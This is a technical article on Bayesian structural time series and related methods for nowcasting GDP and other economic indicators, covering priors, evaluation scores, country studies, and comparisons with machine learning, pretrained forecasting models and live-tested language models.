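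They also give each predictor its own slab variance, which the sampler estimates. This penalizes useful predictors with small effects less than one fixed, very wide slab would. The spike is a narrow normal distribution, so an "excluded" predictor keeps a tiny coefficient instead of dropping out.

### The horseshoe prior

The horseshoe prior does away with the division into included and excluded predictors. Every coefficient has a normal prior whose width is the product of a shared scale and a scale of its own:

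$$\beta_j \sim N(0,\; \sigma_\varepsilon^2\,\nu^2\lambda_j^2), \qquad \nu \sim C^{+}(0,1), \qquad \lambda_j \sim C^{+}(0,1).$$

$C^{+}(0,1)$ is the half-Cauchy distribution, a distribution over positive numbers with a median of 1 and a tail so heavy that its mean is infinite. The shared scale $\nu$ pulls all the coefficients toward zero, and the individual scale $\lambda_j$ lets coefficient $j$ stay large.

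For uncorrelated predictors with variance $s_j^2$ and $n$ observations, the posterior mean of a coefficient, given the scales, is $(1-\kappa_j)$ times its least-squares estimate, where

$$\kappa_j = \frac{1}{1 + n\,s_j^2\,\nu^2\lambda_j^2}.$$

With $n = 100$, $s_j = 1$ and $\nu = 0.01$, a predictor with the median $\lambda_j$ of 1 keeps only 1 percent of its estimate, and one with $\lambda_j = 100$ keeps 99 percent. The half-Cauchy gives values of $\lambda_j$ above 100 a probability of 0.6 percent, so the posterior can still favor them when the evidence is strong. A normal prior on $\lambda_j$ would practically rule them out. The horseshoe prior is named for the U-shaped prior density of $\kappa_j$ when $n s_j^2\nu^2 = 1$, which has peaks at 0 and 1.

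The prior can also describe a dense setting, in which many indicators each matter a little, as opposed to a sparse one with a few strong predictors. In a dense setting the posterior for $\nu$ moves up. At $\nu = 0.1$, the median predictor's estimate shrinks by half.

Like the Bayesian lasso, the horseshoe gives no inclusion probabilities to show a policymaker. Kohns and Bhattacharjee therefore process each draw with a rule that shrinks every coefficient a little further and sets the small ones to zero. A coefficient survives only if

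$$|\beta_j|^3 \sum_t x_{j,t}^2 > 1.$$

With 60 quarters and standardized predictors, the cutoff is about 0.26 percentage points of growth per standard deviation of the predictor. The share of draws in which a coefficient passes the cutoff is used as its inclusion probability. Because the cutoff doesn't change with the units of the target, more coefficients pass when quarterly growth is annualized, which multiplies them by about four. These probabilities therefore aren't comparable with those from a spike-and-slab prior.

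### A coefficient for every month

All of these models use the unrestricted mixed-frequency regression, with a separate column and coefficient for each month of the quarter:

$$y_q = \mu_q + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{m=1}^{3}\beta_{j,m}\,x_{j,q,m} + \varepsilon_q.$$

Averaging the months would force the three coefficients to be equal, which is arithmetically wrong for growth rates. The first-quarter growth of a monthly series is approximately the sum of one third of November's growth, two thirds of December's, all of January's, two thirds of February's and one third of March's.

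Entering each month of the quarter separately triples the number of coefficients, and neighboring months are often correlated. In the draft, the spike-and-slab version tended to pick one month of a series, such as consumer-price inflation in the first month of the quarter, while the horseshoe version spread nearly equal probabilities over all three months of construction spending.

Predictors that the agencies have not yet published enter the model as zeros. Each new release replaces some of these zeros with data, and the forecaster produces a new nowcast.

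### The US test

In the draft's release calendar, Google search data are available only about a week before the jobs report and two weeks before industrial production. The search data for the first month of a quarter are complete on the last day of that month, as are the federal funds rate and a credit spread. An index of policy uncertainty follows on the next business day, the jobs report on the first Friday of the next month, and consumer prices and industrial production in the middle of that month.

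The data and the test changed between the draft and the article.

| | 2020 draft | Published article |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomic series | 13 | 15 |
| Search series | 27 terms | 37 topics and categories |
| Nowcasts per quarter | 31 | 37 |
| Macroeconomic data | Final vintages, in order of release | Vintages available at the time |
| Autoregressive benchmark | Two lags | Four lags |

Using the original vintages removes one source of hindsight, but the search data still contain some because a researcher downloads the whole history at once. For the draft, Kohns and Bhattacharjee downloaded that history seven times in the first week of July 2019 and averaged the results to reduce Google's sampling noise.

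The draft uses seasonally adjusted GDP and leaves out the seasonal component, since this gave better forecasts than modeling the seasonal pattern within BSTS. A possible explanation it gives is that the sample was too small to estimate that component. The models trained on 45 quarters, from mid-2004 to mid-2015, and nowcast the next 15, up to the first quarter of 2019.

### Scoring the whole distribution

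Root-mean-square error judges only the center of the predictive distribution. Kohns and Bhattacharjee add two scores that also judge its spread. The log predictive density score averages the logarithm of the density that the model gave to the published figure:

$$\text{LPDS} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p(y_q \mid \text{draw } i)\right).$$

$Q$ is the number of test quarters, $M$ is the number of posterior draws, and higher is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses two independent draws, $Y$ and $Y'$, from the predictive distribution:

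$$\text{CRPS} = E|Y - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|Y - Y'|.$$

Lower scores are better. The CRPS of a forecast with no spread equals its absolute error, so the CRPS is in the same units as the target. The table shows both scores for a normal predictive distribution centered on 1 percent when actual growth is 2 percent.

| Standard deviation of the forecast | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.23 | 0.73 |
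| 1 | −1.42 | 0.60 |
| 2 | −1.74 | 0.66 |

All three forecasts miss by the same amount. Both scores are best for the forecast whose standard deviation matches the miss, but the log score penalizes the overconfident forecast much more heavily. An outcome ten standard deviations from the center of the forecast would have a log score of about −51, which by itself would lower the average over 15 quarters by more than 3. The CRPS grows only in proportion to the miss, which Kohns and Bhattacharjee consider an advantage in a test this short.

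### Results for US GDP

In the draft, the horseshoe version beat the original BSTS by 30 to 40 percent in both point and density nowcasts, and beat the new spike-and-slab version by 15 to 20 percent in point nowcasts. These figures imply that the new spike-and-slab version's point-nowcast errors were about 12 to 29 percent lower than the original's. Roughly half of the total gain therefore came from the new trend and the learned model size, and the rest from the horseshoe. No version combined the new trend with the old spike-and-slab prior, so the contribution of the trend alone is unknown.

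Kohns and Bhattacharjee don't say whether the original BSTS beat the simple autoregression, a minimum standard for a nowcasting model with dozens of indicators. They plot the original on a separate axis from the other models for readability, and they test only the new versions against the autoregression. At the start of the quarter, the original was probably much less accurate than the autoregression, which has only two lags. According to the draft, the new versions overtook the autoregression in point nowcasts only after some monthly data had arrived, and the original's errors were 43 to 67 percent larger than those of the best new version.

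Search data helped mainly before the macroeconomic data came out. The draft found modest gains in point accuracy, and only at the first search release of each quarter. The period from 2015 to 2019 contained no recession, and search data had also added little to nowcasts of jobless claims outside recessions.

The most useful search predictor in the draft was the phrase "real gdp growth", which had a negative coefficient. Kohns and Bhattacharjee think people search for it when they expect bad news. The article replaced individual phrases with Google's topics and categories, and "business news" and "investing" became the most useful predictors. They interpret these as signs of economic anxiety and changes in wealth. Both interpretations are plausible, but they made them after seeing the results, and the change in the top predictor shows how much the interpretation depends on which predictors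 the model can choose from.

In an appendix to the article, Kohns and Bhattacharjee tested the trend by replacing it with lags of GDP growth and of past errors (an ARMA model), while keeping the monthly predictors and the horseshoe prior. The ARMA version had clearly worse point and density nowcasts, even though they chose the number of lags that did best on the test quarters. The slow trend followed long-run growth, and the monthly data accounted for the deep troughs and sharp peaks, while the lagged terms were small and erratic. Because both models had the same predictors and prior, this is better evidence for the structural part of BSTS than the comparison with the original.

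An RMSE computed from 15 independent quarters has a sampling error of about 18 percent of its value. The uncertainty about the gap between two models is smaller because their errors tend to move together, but 15 test quarters are still too few to establish the horseshoe's 15 to 20 percent lead over the spike-and-slab version.

### A simulation with known answers

Kohns and Bhattacharjee also generated artificial data with 150 observations and 300 predictors. In the sparse designs, five predictors had nonzero coefficients, ranging from 1 down to 1/5. In the dense designs, each predictor had a two-in-three chance of a coefficient of 1/3, so about 200 mattered, more than the number of observations. They simulated 20 samples for each design and varied whether the trend's level and slope changed over time. The table gives the range of errors in the estimated coefficients across four combinations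 of these settings.

| Design | Horseshoe | New spike-and-slab | Original BSTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.034–0.036 | 0.035–0.038 | 0.020–0.021 |
| Dense | 0.281–0.293 | 0.415–0.421 | 0.567–0.795 |

The original BSTS had the lowest error in every sparse design, with 0.020 against 0.034 in the first. Its lead is partly due to Kohns and Bhattacharjee setting its expected model size to the true number of relevant predictors, which no forecaster would know. Its losses in the dense designs are stronger evidence because it had the same advantage there. In the worst case, with a moving level and a constant slope, its error was 0.795, against 0.293 for the horseshoe.

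Kohns and Bhattacharjee found the same kind of trend in US growth as in that worst case. It is less clear whether GDP also depends on many predictors, because the models fitted to the real data used fairly few. The simulation also measures errors in coefficients, which matter less for nowcasts when predictors are correlated, as neighboring ones were in the simulation.

The same simulations help interpret the ratio of 3.74 for a moving level in US growth. When the true level was constant, the horseshoe version gave average ratios between 0.70 and 1.49, so 3.74 would be unusual as a false alarm. But with the new spike-and-slab prior, the average reached 3.05 in a dense design that also had a constant level. Predictors that the regression misses can apparently show up in the test as movement in the trend.

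### The pandemic and fat tails

The hardest test for quarterly models was 2020, when GDP fell and rebounded far more sharply than at any earlier time in the data. Kohns and Bhattacharjee report in their summary of *Nowcasting Growth using Google Trends Data* for the National Institute of Economic and Social Research that search data improved precision before the macroeconomic figures arrived, "particularly during the pandemic". The article describes the benefit mostly as a better account of the uncertainty during the recession and recovery.

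A single extreme quarter can damage a model with normal errors long after it has passed. The sampler has to explain the collapse somehow, by bending the coefficients, moving the level or raising the noise variance for every quarter. Kohns and Bhattacharjee therefore gave the errors fat tails by letting each quarter's noise have its own variance multiplier:

$$\varepsilon_t \sim N(0,\; \sigma_\varepsilon^2\psi_t), \qquad \frac{1}{\psi_t} \sim \mathrm{Gamma}\!\left(\frac{\eta}{2},\frac{\eta}{2}\right).$$

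Averaged over $\psi_t$, the errors follow a Student's $t$ distribution with $\eta$ degrees of freedom, and the model estimates $\eta$ between 2 and 50. A quarter with an error of $z$ standard deviations gets an average weight of $(\eta+1)/(\eta+z^2)$ in the next round of estimation. With $\eta = 4$, an error of one standard deviation gets full weight and an error of ten gets about 5 percent. With $\eta = 50$, which is close to normal errors, an error of ten standard deviations gets 34 percent.

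Kohns and Bhattacharjee found that the fat-tailed version revised its nowcasts sooner when the monthly data changed, even though it is built to ignore outliers. This is likely because it doesn't have to raise the noise variance for every quarter, so new data keep more influence. They added fat tails with the pandemic in mind, so a later crisis would be a better test.

*Factor-augmented sparse MIDAS regressions with an application to nowcasting* (2023) reaches a related result with a different method, which adds common factors from many macroeconomic series to a small set of selected predictors. MIDAS (mixed data sampling) regresses a low-frequency series on higher-frequency ones. The factors improved GDP nowcasts most in crisis periods such as the pandemic. Using only a few selected predictors may therefore reduce accuracy most when accuracy is most valuable.

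*Flexible Bayesian MIDAS* (Kohns and Potjagailo, 2025) extends the approach for UK GDP growth, keeping a moving trend but letting the variances of both the trend shocks and the noise change over time (stochastic volatility). The horseshoe treats January, February and March of one indicator as three unrelated predictors, whereas this model shrinks them as a group and gives one inclusion probability for the group. The UK results suggest that this grouping improves the nowcasts. A 2023 Bank of England working paper by Kohns and Potjagailo also allowed for fat tails in the growth series. With these changes, the model shares little with the original BSTS beyond a drifting trend plus a regression.

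### Tanzania

More than 60 countries publish no quarterly GDP, and about 20 countries in sub-Saharan Africa take more than three months to publish it. *Nowcasting Growth Using the Bayesian Structural Time Series Model* (Lee 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, applies the original BSTS to Tanzania, where data are published slowly.

The series runs for 68 quarters, from the first quarter of 2008 to the end of 2024. The 31 indicators include money and credit, exports and imports, government revenue and spending, tourist arrivals, electricity, cement, rainfall, an index of crop stress, oil and cotton prices, and business surveys from abroad. Lee mostly averaged or lagged them to fit the quarters. Tanzania has no archive of earlier vintages, so the test uses the current version of the data in date order.

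Lee modeled the logarithm of GDP and converted the nowcasts to year-on-year growth. The slope of log GDP is the growth rate, so a drifting slope lets long-run growth shift, as a drifting level does in the US model of growth rates. Lee's local linear trend is therefore close to the trend that the US data supported, and the objection to a drifting slope doesn't apply to it.

### How Lee chose the settings

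Lee ran BSTS with a grid of prior guesses for the level, slope and seasonal standard deviations and for the expected model size. For each combination, Lee refitted the model every quarter and predicted the next, from the first quarter of 2021 to the last of 2024. The final nowcast was the simple average of the predictions from the twenty combinations with the lowest RMSE.

That average had an RMSE of 0.46 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for a first-order autoregression. The Diebold–Mariano p-value was 0.009 against the autoregression and 0.002 against a naive forecast. Dropping two volatile quarters around the crop failure of late 2022 made little difference.

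Lee chose the combinations using the same 16 quarters that produced the 0.46, so the figure is too favorable, and the p-values aren't adjusted for the search. The best combination scored 0.42 and the tenth best 0.65. Even the tenth beat the autoregression by 19 percent, which suggests some of the gain is real. Choosing the settings on quarters before 2021 and scoring them from 2021 on would have shown how much of the gain is real.

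The benchmarks were also weak. Lee compared BSTS with the autoregression, the naive forecast and a five-year average for the same quarter, none of which used the 31 indicators. Lee gives no score for BSTS without the indicators. The regression contributed only marginally to predictions after the recovery from the pandemic, so most of BSTS's advantage may come from the trend and the seasonal pattern.

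Business surveys of emerging markets had the highest inclusion probabilities, between 40 and 50 percent, which Lee interprets as a sign that external demand is important. But the best-performing settings gave indicators a prior inclusion probability of 50 to 60 percent. A predictor that falls from 50 to 45 percent has lost about a fifth of its odds of inclusion. Nearly identical surveys may have split the probability between them, so the decline isn't evidence against the importance of external demand, but the probabilities are hardly evidence for it. In the best combination, the prior mean number of predictors was 14 and the posterior mean was 3.1.

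Lee shows how much this setting matters in a separate model of growth in Tanzanian agriculture, which uses 130 regional satellite measures of vegetation as predictors. When the prior expected share of relevant predictors was 3 percent, the trend and seasonal pattern explained most of the movement in growth. When it was 85 percent, or about 110 predictors for fewer than 70 quarters of data, the regression explained much of that movement instead.

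The accuracy of GDP nowcasts depended most on the prior for the slope. A very small prior standard deviation made the trend too rigid to follow turning points, and a large one let in noise. Lee got stable results with values of 2 to 5 percent of the series' standard deviation, and recommends starting from a broad grid for any other country.

### Longer horizons and changing coefficients

Three quarters ahead, the best combination had an RMSE of 0.77, and the next nine were between 0.79 and 0.81. Lee gives no benchmark for this horizon, so it's hard to judge these errors. The best settings set the expected number of predictors at only two to six, and the models included between 0.2 and 1.4 on average, so these forecasts come almost entirely from the trend and the seasonal pattern. The best settings also let the level move more, because a trend that is too stiff builds up a bias over several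 quarters.

Lee allowed only the rainfall coefficient to drift. It was negative in the early years, which included serious floods, turned positive in 2016, when rain seems to have helped crops, and weakened from 2017. These shifts are plausible, but the reduction in errors was in-sample and came mostly from the early part of the data. A coefficient that can change every quarter will fit 68 quarters better than a fixed one even if the relationship is constant.

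The forecast intervals also look too wide. In the best one-quarter model, the estimated standard deviation of the level shocks is 0.015. If that is in log GDP, like the target, it is about 1.5 percent of GDP, and a 95 percent interval would extend at least 2.9 percentage points on either side of the nowcast, whereas the typical error in the test period was less than half a point. Tanzanian growth became much steadier after the pandemic, but a model with constant variances averages the calm years with the turbulent ones. Lee suggests adding time-varying volatility, which Kohns and Potjagailo had already included in their UK model.

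With 68 quarters of data, BSTS could follow a shifting trend and a seasonal pattern and beat very simple rules, but the data were not enough to identify with any confidence which of the 31 indicators matter. Lee acknowledges that spike-and-slab selection may leave out informative predictors in short samples, and recommends dynamic factor models where many indicators move together or the data are very irregular. For Tanzania, BSTS is appealing in practice because a policymaker can see how much of each nowcast comes from the trend, the season and each indicator.

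## How does it compare with machine learning and language models?

Few published studies seem to compare BSTS with modern machine learning on economic data, and the most detailed one tests forecasts instead of nowcasts. Larger evaluations of neural networks, pretrained forecasting models and language models leave out BSTS but include methods closely related to its components, such as the lasso and ARIMA, so they offer some indirect evidence about it.

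### Forecasts of climate policy uncertainty

*Probabilistic Forecasting of Climate Policy Uncertainty* covers three monthly indices of how much newspapers write about uncertainty in climate policy. The main US index draws on eight newspapers and starts in April 1987. A second US index and a global one, which combines newspapers from twelve countries, start in January 2000. All three end in June 2023.

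The researchers used four statistical screens to narrow 137 US economic and financial series to 60, then added 30 Google search terms such as "carbon tax" and "climate risk". They gave these predictors to BSTS and seven other models. ARFIMA is a version of ARIMA in which the effect of past values fades more slowly. The autoregressive neural network passes recent values through one small layer of artificial neurons, while N-BEATS and NHiTS are deep networks with many layers. DLinear and NLinear are little more than a linear map from past values to future ones.

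The researchers cut off the data 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before the end and predicted every later month. A nowcaster would have had the previous month's figure and the current month's searches. Success in this test depends mostly on predicting the trend, so a model could do well and still react slowly to a sudden change. The table gives the RMSE in index points for the main US index, which averaged 95 up to June 2021.

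| Method | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSTS | 10.7 | 24.2 | 44.2 | 66.4 |
| ARFIMA | 7.4 | 47.2 | 59.8 | 103.2 |
| ARIMA | 38.8 | 33.9 | 66.7 | 91.1 |
| Autoregressive neural network | 21.1 | 25.7 | 59.7 | 77.4 |
| NLinear | 53.2 | 61.3 | 82.8 | 102.8 |
| DLinear | 87.5 | 83.3 | 87.7 | 112.5 |
| NHiTS | 42.6 | 84.4 | 107.1 | 116.0 |
| N-BEATS | 118.7 | 139.2 | 177.0 | 109.3 |

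BSTS had the lowest error at every horizon except three months. For the other two indices the picture is more mixed. Dividing the RMSE of BSTS by that of its best rival gives these ratios:

| Index | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main US | 1.44 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Second US | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.85 | 0.88 |
| Global | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

BSTS comes first in nine of the twelve cases, including all three at 24 months. The cases are far from independent, though, because each horizon has a single test window, all the windows end in June 2023, and the longer ones contain the shorter ones. The three-month errors come from only three published figures.

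### Did the test data choose the model?

The researchers don't describe a validation period, so it is unclear whether the RMSE they used to choose the BSTS components came from the training months or the test months.

The choice of components is a little suspicious. For the main US index, the three-month model has a local level, an autoregressive part and a seasonal pattern, while the twelve-month model has only a local linear trend. Their training samples, of 432 and 423 months, differ only in the last nine months, so choosing components by their fit to the training data should have produced nearly the same components for both. The researchers either held back a few months at the end of each training sample, which would be legitimate, or compared the candidate models on the test months.

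The selection was noisy in either case. Tests found seasonality only in the main US index, yet the 24-month model for the global index has a seasonal pattern. The 24-month model for the main US index includes both a local level and a local linear trend, so it has two random-walk levels that could not be distinguished with any amount of data.

Four kinds of component can be combined in 15 ways. If chance moved each combination's test RMSE independently by 10 percent, the best would look about 17 percent better than the average. At 24 months, BSTS leads its best rival by 12 to 16 percent. Choosing the combination by its RMSE on the test months could therefore explain the whole lead, though there is no proof that this happened.

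### What the predictors did

The researchers write that they used only information available at the time, but bsts needs values of 90 predictors for up to two years ahead, and that statement doesn't explain how they obtained them. If they used the values published later, the models were given information about the future state of the economy. That might not change the ranking, since the rival models used predictors too, but the reported errors would be too small for every model.

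Adding search terms made several of the networks much less accurate. With only the 60 economic series, NLinear's six-month RMSE for the main US index was 23.7, slightly better than BSTS's 24.4. With the search terms, NLinear's RMSE rose to 61.3, while BSTS's barely changed. BSTS had the lowest RMSE in nine of twelve cases with search terms and in six without them, but it led at 24 months for every index in both settings.

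Spike-and-slab selection is a plausible reason for this stability, because it can drop a useless predictor and the networks have no explicit way to do so. This helps an analyst who has a long list of candidate predictors and no time to prune it, but it matters less to one who would leave the search terms out of NLinear anyway.

Search terms helped BSTS less than the researchers' description of a consistent improvement suggests. For the main US index, adding them raised the RMSE by 3 percent at three months and 5 percent at twelve, and lowered it by 1 percent at six months and 9 percent at 24. Google's index starts in 2004, so the first 201 months of that sample must contain filler values, which can't have helped the model estimate the coefficients.

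The published tables also contain copying mistakes. For the second US index, the twelve-month forecast errors of ARFIMA without search terms are identical to those of the autoregressive neural network with search terms, on all five measures and to three decimal places. One of the two columns must be wrong, so the rankings for that index are less reliable.

The most useful result for BSTS users may come from a test of fixed against drifting coefficients. Fixed coefficients gave a lower RMSE in ten of twelve cases, often by a wide margin. For the main US index at three months, RMSE was 10.7 with fixed coefficients and 64.7 with drifting ones. This supports the earlier advice to let only one or two coefficients drift. However, the test doesn't show how much of the difference is due to drift, because the drifting version probably also lost its spike-and-slab selection.

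Despite its title, the study measures the accuracy of point forecasts only. It plots 95 percent intervals for the six-month forecasts but reports no coverage rates or density scores, so it does not show whether BSTS produced better uncertainty estimates than the other methods.

### Machine learning on short GDP series

Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn (2025), in *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms*, ran a much broader comparison for the International Monetary Fund, testing seven econometric models and eleven machine-learning algorithms on GDP growth in six countries. Each quarter from early 2018 to early 2024, they refitted every method and nowcast that quarter's growth, assuming that all of the quarter's monthly indicators had already been published.

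The table shows the RMSE of six methods, in percentage points of growth. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and an LSTM is a neural network designed for sequences. The elastic net is a lasso that also penalizes squared coefficients.

| Country | Quarters of complete data | Indicators | ARIMA | Bridge | Dynamic factor | Elastic net | Random forest | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
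| China | 76 | 90 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| France | 96 | 77 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| India | 92 | 15 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Mauritius | 40 | 13 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Türkiye | 76 | 55 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Vietnam | 51 | 26 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Bridge equations and the dynamic factor model each came first in two countries, and the lasso or elastic net came first in Mauritius and Türkiye. (The paper's introduction names India instead of Mauritius, but the errors for India contradict this.) No forest, boosted tree or neural network came first in any country. Bridge equations were among the top four methods in five of the six countries.

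Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn attribute this to short data series. More than half of the world's countries have fewer than 100 GDP observations, and the longest series have about 300. A flexible method can fit thresholds and interactions in addition to straight lines, so it needs many observations to distinguish real patterns from chance. A linear method ignores thresholds and interactions, so it has far less to estimate. Using a penalty or a few common factors reduces the estimation burden further.

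They tested the argument on simulated economies with 120 monthly indicators, which make 360 columns when each month of the quarter gets a separate column. In one version GDP depends linearly on its drivers, and in another it also depends on their squares and interactions. The errors below are relative to those of a first-order autoregression. The three-pass filter builds a single factor that gives more weight to indicators that move with GDP.

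| Relationship | Quarters | Three-pass filter | Elastic net | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| Linear | 200 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| With interactions | 40 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| With interactions | 100 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| With interactions | 200 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.14 |

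Even in the lower half, where interactions exist, the random forest can barely use them with 200 quarters (50 years) of data. The neural network did worse than the autoregression there at every sample size, though it was small, with a single hidden layer.

Some details of the country tests favor the econometric models, and others favor the machine-learning methods. For the econometric models, Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn added and dropped indicators until they found the set with the lowest RMSE, which would make those models look more accurate than they are if the RMSE came from the test quarters. For the machine-learning methods, they tried two ways of converting monthly data to quarterly data and reported the better result.

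Their pandemic results also call for caution, because the ARIMA benchmark for that period may contain a mistake. In India, Mauritius and Vietnam, no method beat ARIMA between 2020 and 2022. But the ARIMA error for Mauritius is 1 point in those twelve quarters and 8 points over all 25, which would require an implausible error of about 11 points in the calm quarters.

The argument about short series mostly favors BSTS. Its regression is linear and drops most predictors, much like the lasso, so it belongs to the group that did well. PRISM, which beat it on jobless claims, is also a lasso. But the simulation favors methods that pool many indicators, because all the indicators share common factors with GDP. The original BSTS assumes that few predictors are useful, and it did poorly in the dense simulations by Kohns and Bhattacharjee. The IMF comparison also included no model that combines a drifting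 trend with indicators, so it doesn't show whether that trend would have helped.

Attolico's results were more favorable to neural networks. The Singapore data cover about 70 variables over 134 quarters, from 1990 to mid-2023, and the nowcasts start in 2017. Penalized regressions, neural networks, and methods that compress the predictors into a few components typically cut nowcast errors by 40 to 60 percent relative to the benchmarks, which included a dynamic factor model. Averaging the strongest models reduced the errors further. Random forests and boosted trees did not consistently achieve gains of that size.

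The two studies agree on penalized regression but not on the dynamic factor model, which was one of the best methods in the IMF's test and a benchmark that other methods beat in Singapore's. A factor model has many settings, including the number of factors and the choice of indicators, so the conflict probably has as much to do with how carefully each study set up its model as with differences between the economies. When BSTS is the benchmark, its performance may also depend on how carefully it was set up.

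### Forecasting models trained in advance

A BSTS model is fitted only to the data an analyst gives it. Companies have recently built forecasting models trained in advance on millions of unrelated series, such as electricity demand, traffic and retail sales. A user supplies the past values of a new series and gets a forecast without fitting a model, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. Amazon's Chronos, for example, turns numbers into tokens and predicts the next tokens with an architecture originally built for text.

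In principle, a time-series foundation model can get around the shortage of GDP data because it has already been trained on many trends, cycles and sudden breaks in other series. In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) tested Chronos, Nixtla's TimeGPT and Salesforce's Moirai on New Zealand's GDP growth from 1999 to 2024, both nationally and in three broad sectors, using only each series' own past. The benchmarks were the last value, ARIMA, and two models run by the country's central bank, one based on boosting and one on common factors.

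Jetwiriyanon and colleagues report that the pretrained models matched or beat the classical ones in both calm and volatile periods. Every method lost accuracy during sudden shocks, but the pretrained models recovered faster. The result is impressive because the pretrained models used no indicators, whereas the central bank's models use many.

But the comparison with the central bank may be unfair. The bank made its forecasts from the figures available at the time. If the pretrained models were given today's revised series instead, they had better data. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues note that revisions to GDP can be large enough to reverse the sign of growth.

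It is also hard to know whether the models were trained on economic series covering 2008 and 2020, either New Zealand's own GDP or that of countries that went through the same crises. Data on dozens of economies that collapsed and rebounded in 2020 would give a model a hint about New Zealand that no forecaster had in March of that year.

BSTS is fitted only to the data the analyst supplies, so it avoids the hindsight that a language model can pick up in pretraining. Hindsight can still enter through revised figures or a search-term list drawn up later, but the analyst can find and remove it. Removing it from a pretrained model would require retraining on older data, which few outsiders can do.

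Zero-shot models do not solve the problem of estimating uncertainty either. Besher and colleagues tested many approaches to probabilistic forecasting and found that none was best overall, and that the ranking depended on whether they valued accuracy, reliable intervals or speed.

### Language models tested live

Memorization is a more serious problem for language models. Suppose a researcher asks a model trained in 2025 to nowcast US unemployment for April 2020, using only what people knew at the time. The training text contains thousands of news stories that give the answer, 14.7 percent. An accurate reply could come from reasoning or from recall, and the researcher can't easily tell which.

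*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by scoring only nowcasts made before the official figure was published. Its test, LiveMacroEval, covers sixteen US indicators, including GDP, consumer prices, payrolls and housing starts. Language models with web search nowcast each indicator every hour, from the last week of the month being measured until the official release. When the models continued for five days after a release, their nowcasts jumped to the published value. A model with web search will therefore find a published figure, even one too recent for its training data.

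The main run tested four models on figures for November 2025 to March 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a larger and a smaller version of Alibaba's Qwen3. Stronger models have since replaced them. The benchmarks were the median forecast of economists surveyed by Bloomberg, nowcasts from five regional Federal Reserve banks, and an automatic ARIMA model for each series.

To combine sixteen indicators in one score, Zhao and colleagues weight each by how much it moves the stock market. For release $i$, let $X_i^c$ be the Bloomberg consensus, $\hat{X}_i$ the model's last nowcast and $\sigma_i$ the typical size of a surprise. The nowcast implies a stock return around the release of

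$$\hat{r}_i = \beta_i\,\frac{\hat{X}_i - X_i^c}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\beta_i$ comes from past releases. The consensus implies no surprise and hence a return of zero. With $r_i$ for the actual return, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_i r_i^2 - \sum_i (r_i-\hat{r}_i)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2 + \sum_i (r_i-\hat{r}_i)^2}.$$

Suppose stocks move by 0.4 and −0.2 percent after two releases, and the nowcasts imply moves of 0.1 and −0.1 percent. The consensus implies no move, so its squared error is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. The model's is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, so its score is (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.20 + 0.10) = 0.33. A score of 0 means the model ties with the consensus. Even a perfect nowcaster would score below 1, because stock prices also move for reasons unrelated to the release.

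GPT-5 tied with the consensus, scoring +0.004. The larger Qwen3 model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly lower but above ARIMA, and the smaller Qwen3 model did about as well as ARIMA. The models did better than the economists on production and housing and worse on spending and inflation. Consumer prices, retail sales and the price index for personal consumption accounted for 87 percent of the average model's shortfall.

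Zhao and colleagues also simulated hourly one-dollar bets at prediction-market prices. On GDP, three of the four language models earned more than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, and only the New York Fed's nowcast earned more than all four. On unemployment, the best language model beat the Chicago Fed. On consumer prices, the Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg consensus beat every language model. These results are weaker evidence than the number of bets suggests. For example, GPT-5's 1,423 bets on GDP in one window all depended on a single release.

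The ARIMA baseline is the best indication of how BSTS would score. A local level model without predictors makes the same forecasts as an ARIMA model that differences the series once and uses one past error, and the local linear trend has a similar equivalent. BSTS without predictors would therefore probably score close to ARIMA, behind most of the language models. How much monthly indicators or search data would improve that score is unknown. They would have to improve it enough to match a consensus of professionals who already follow the same indicators.

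Running BSTS live alongside the language models would be easy, but it would take time to learn which is more accurate. A researcher can test BSTS on twenty years of past data in an afternoon, but a language model may have seen those data in training, so only its live nowcasts provide a clean test. Five months of nowcasts for sixteen indicators cover fewer than 80 releases, none of them during a recession, when search data have helped BSTS most.

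A follow-up in July and August 2026 compared three ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model scored −0.080 with a plain prompt and −0.055 with a commercial financial-analysis tool, a difference within the margin of error. A team of agents, in which one did the research and another independently checked the result, scored +0.020.

The team did better partly because it strayed less from the consensus. Its predicted surprises averaged 0.26 of the usual size, compared with 0.97 for the plain prompt and 0.62 for the surprises that actually occurred. It also got the direction right in 54 percent of releases, against 38 percent. If $g$ is the size of the predicted surprise, $s$ that of the actual one and $p$ the chance of getting the direction right, departing from the consensus lowers the expected squared error only when

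$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{g}{4s}.$$

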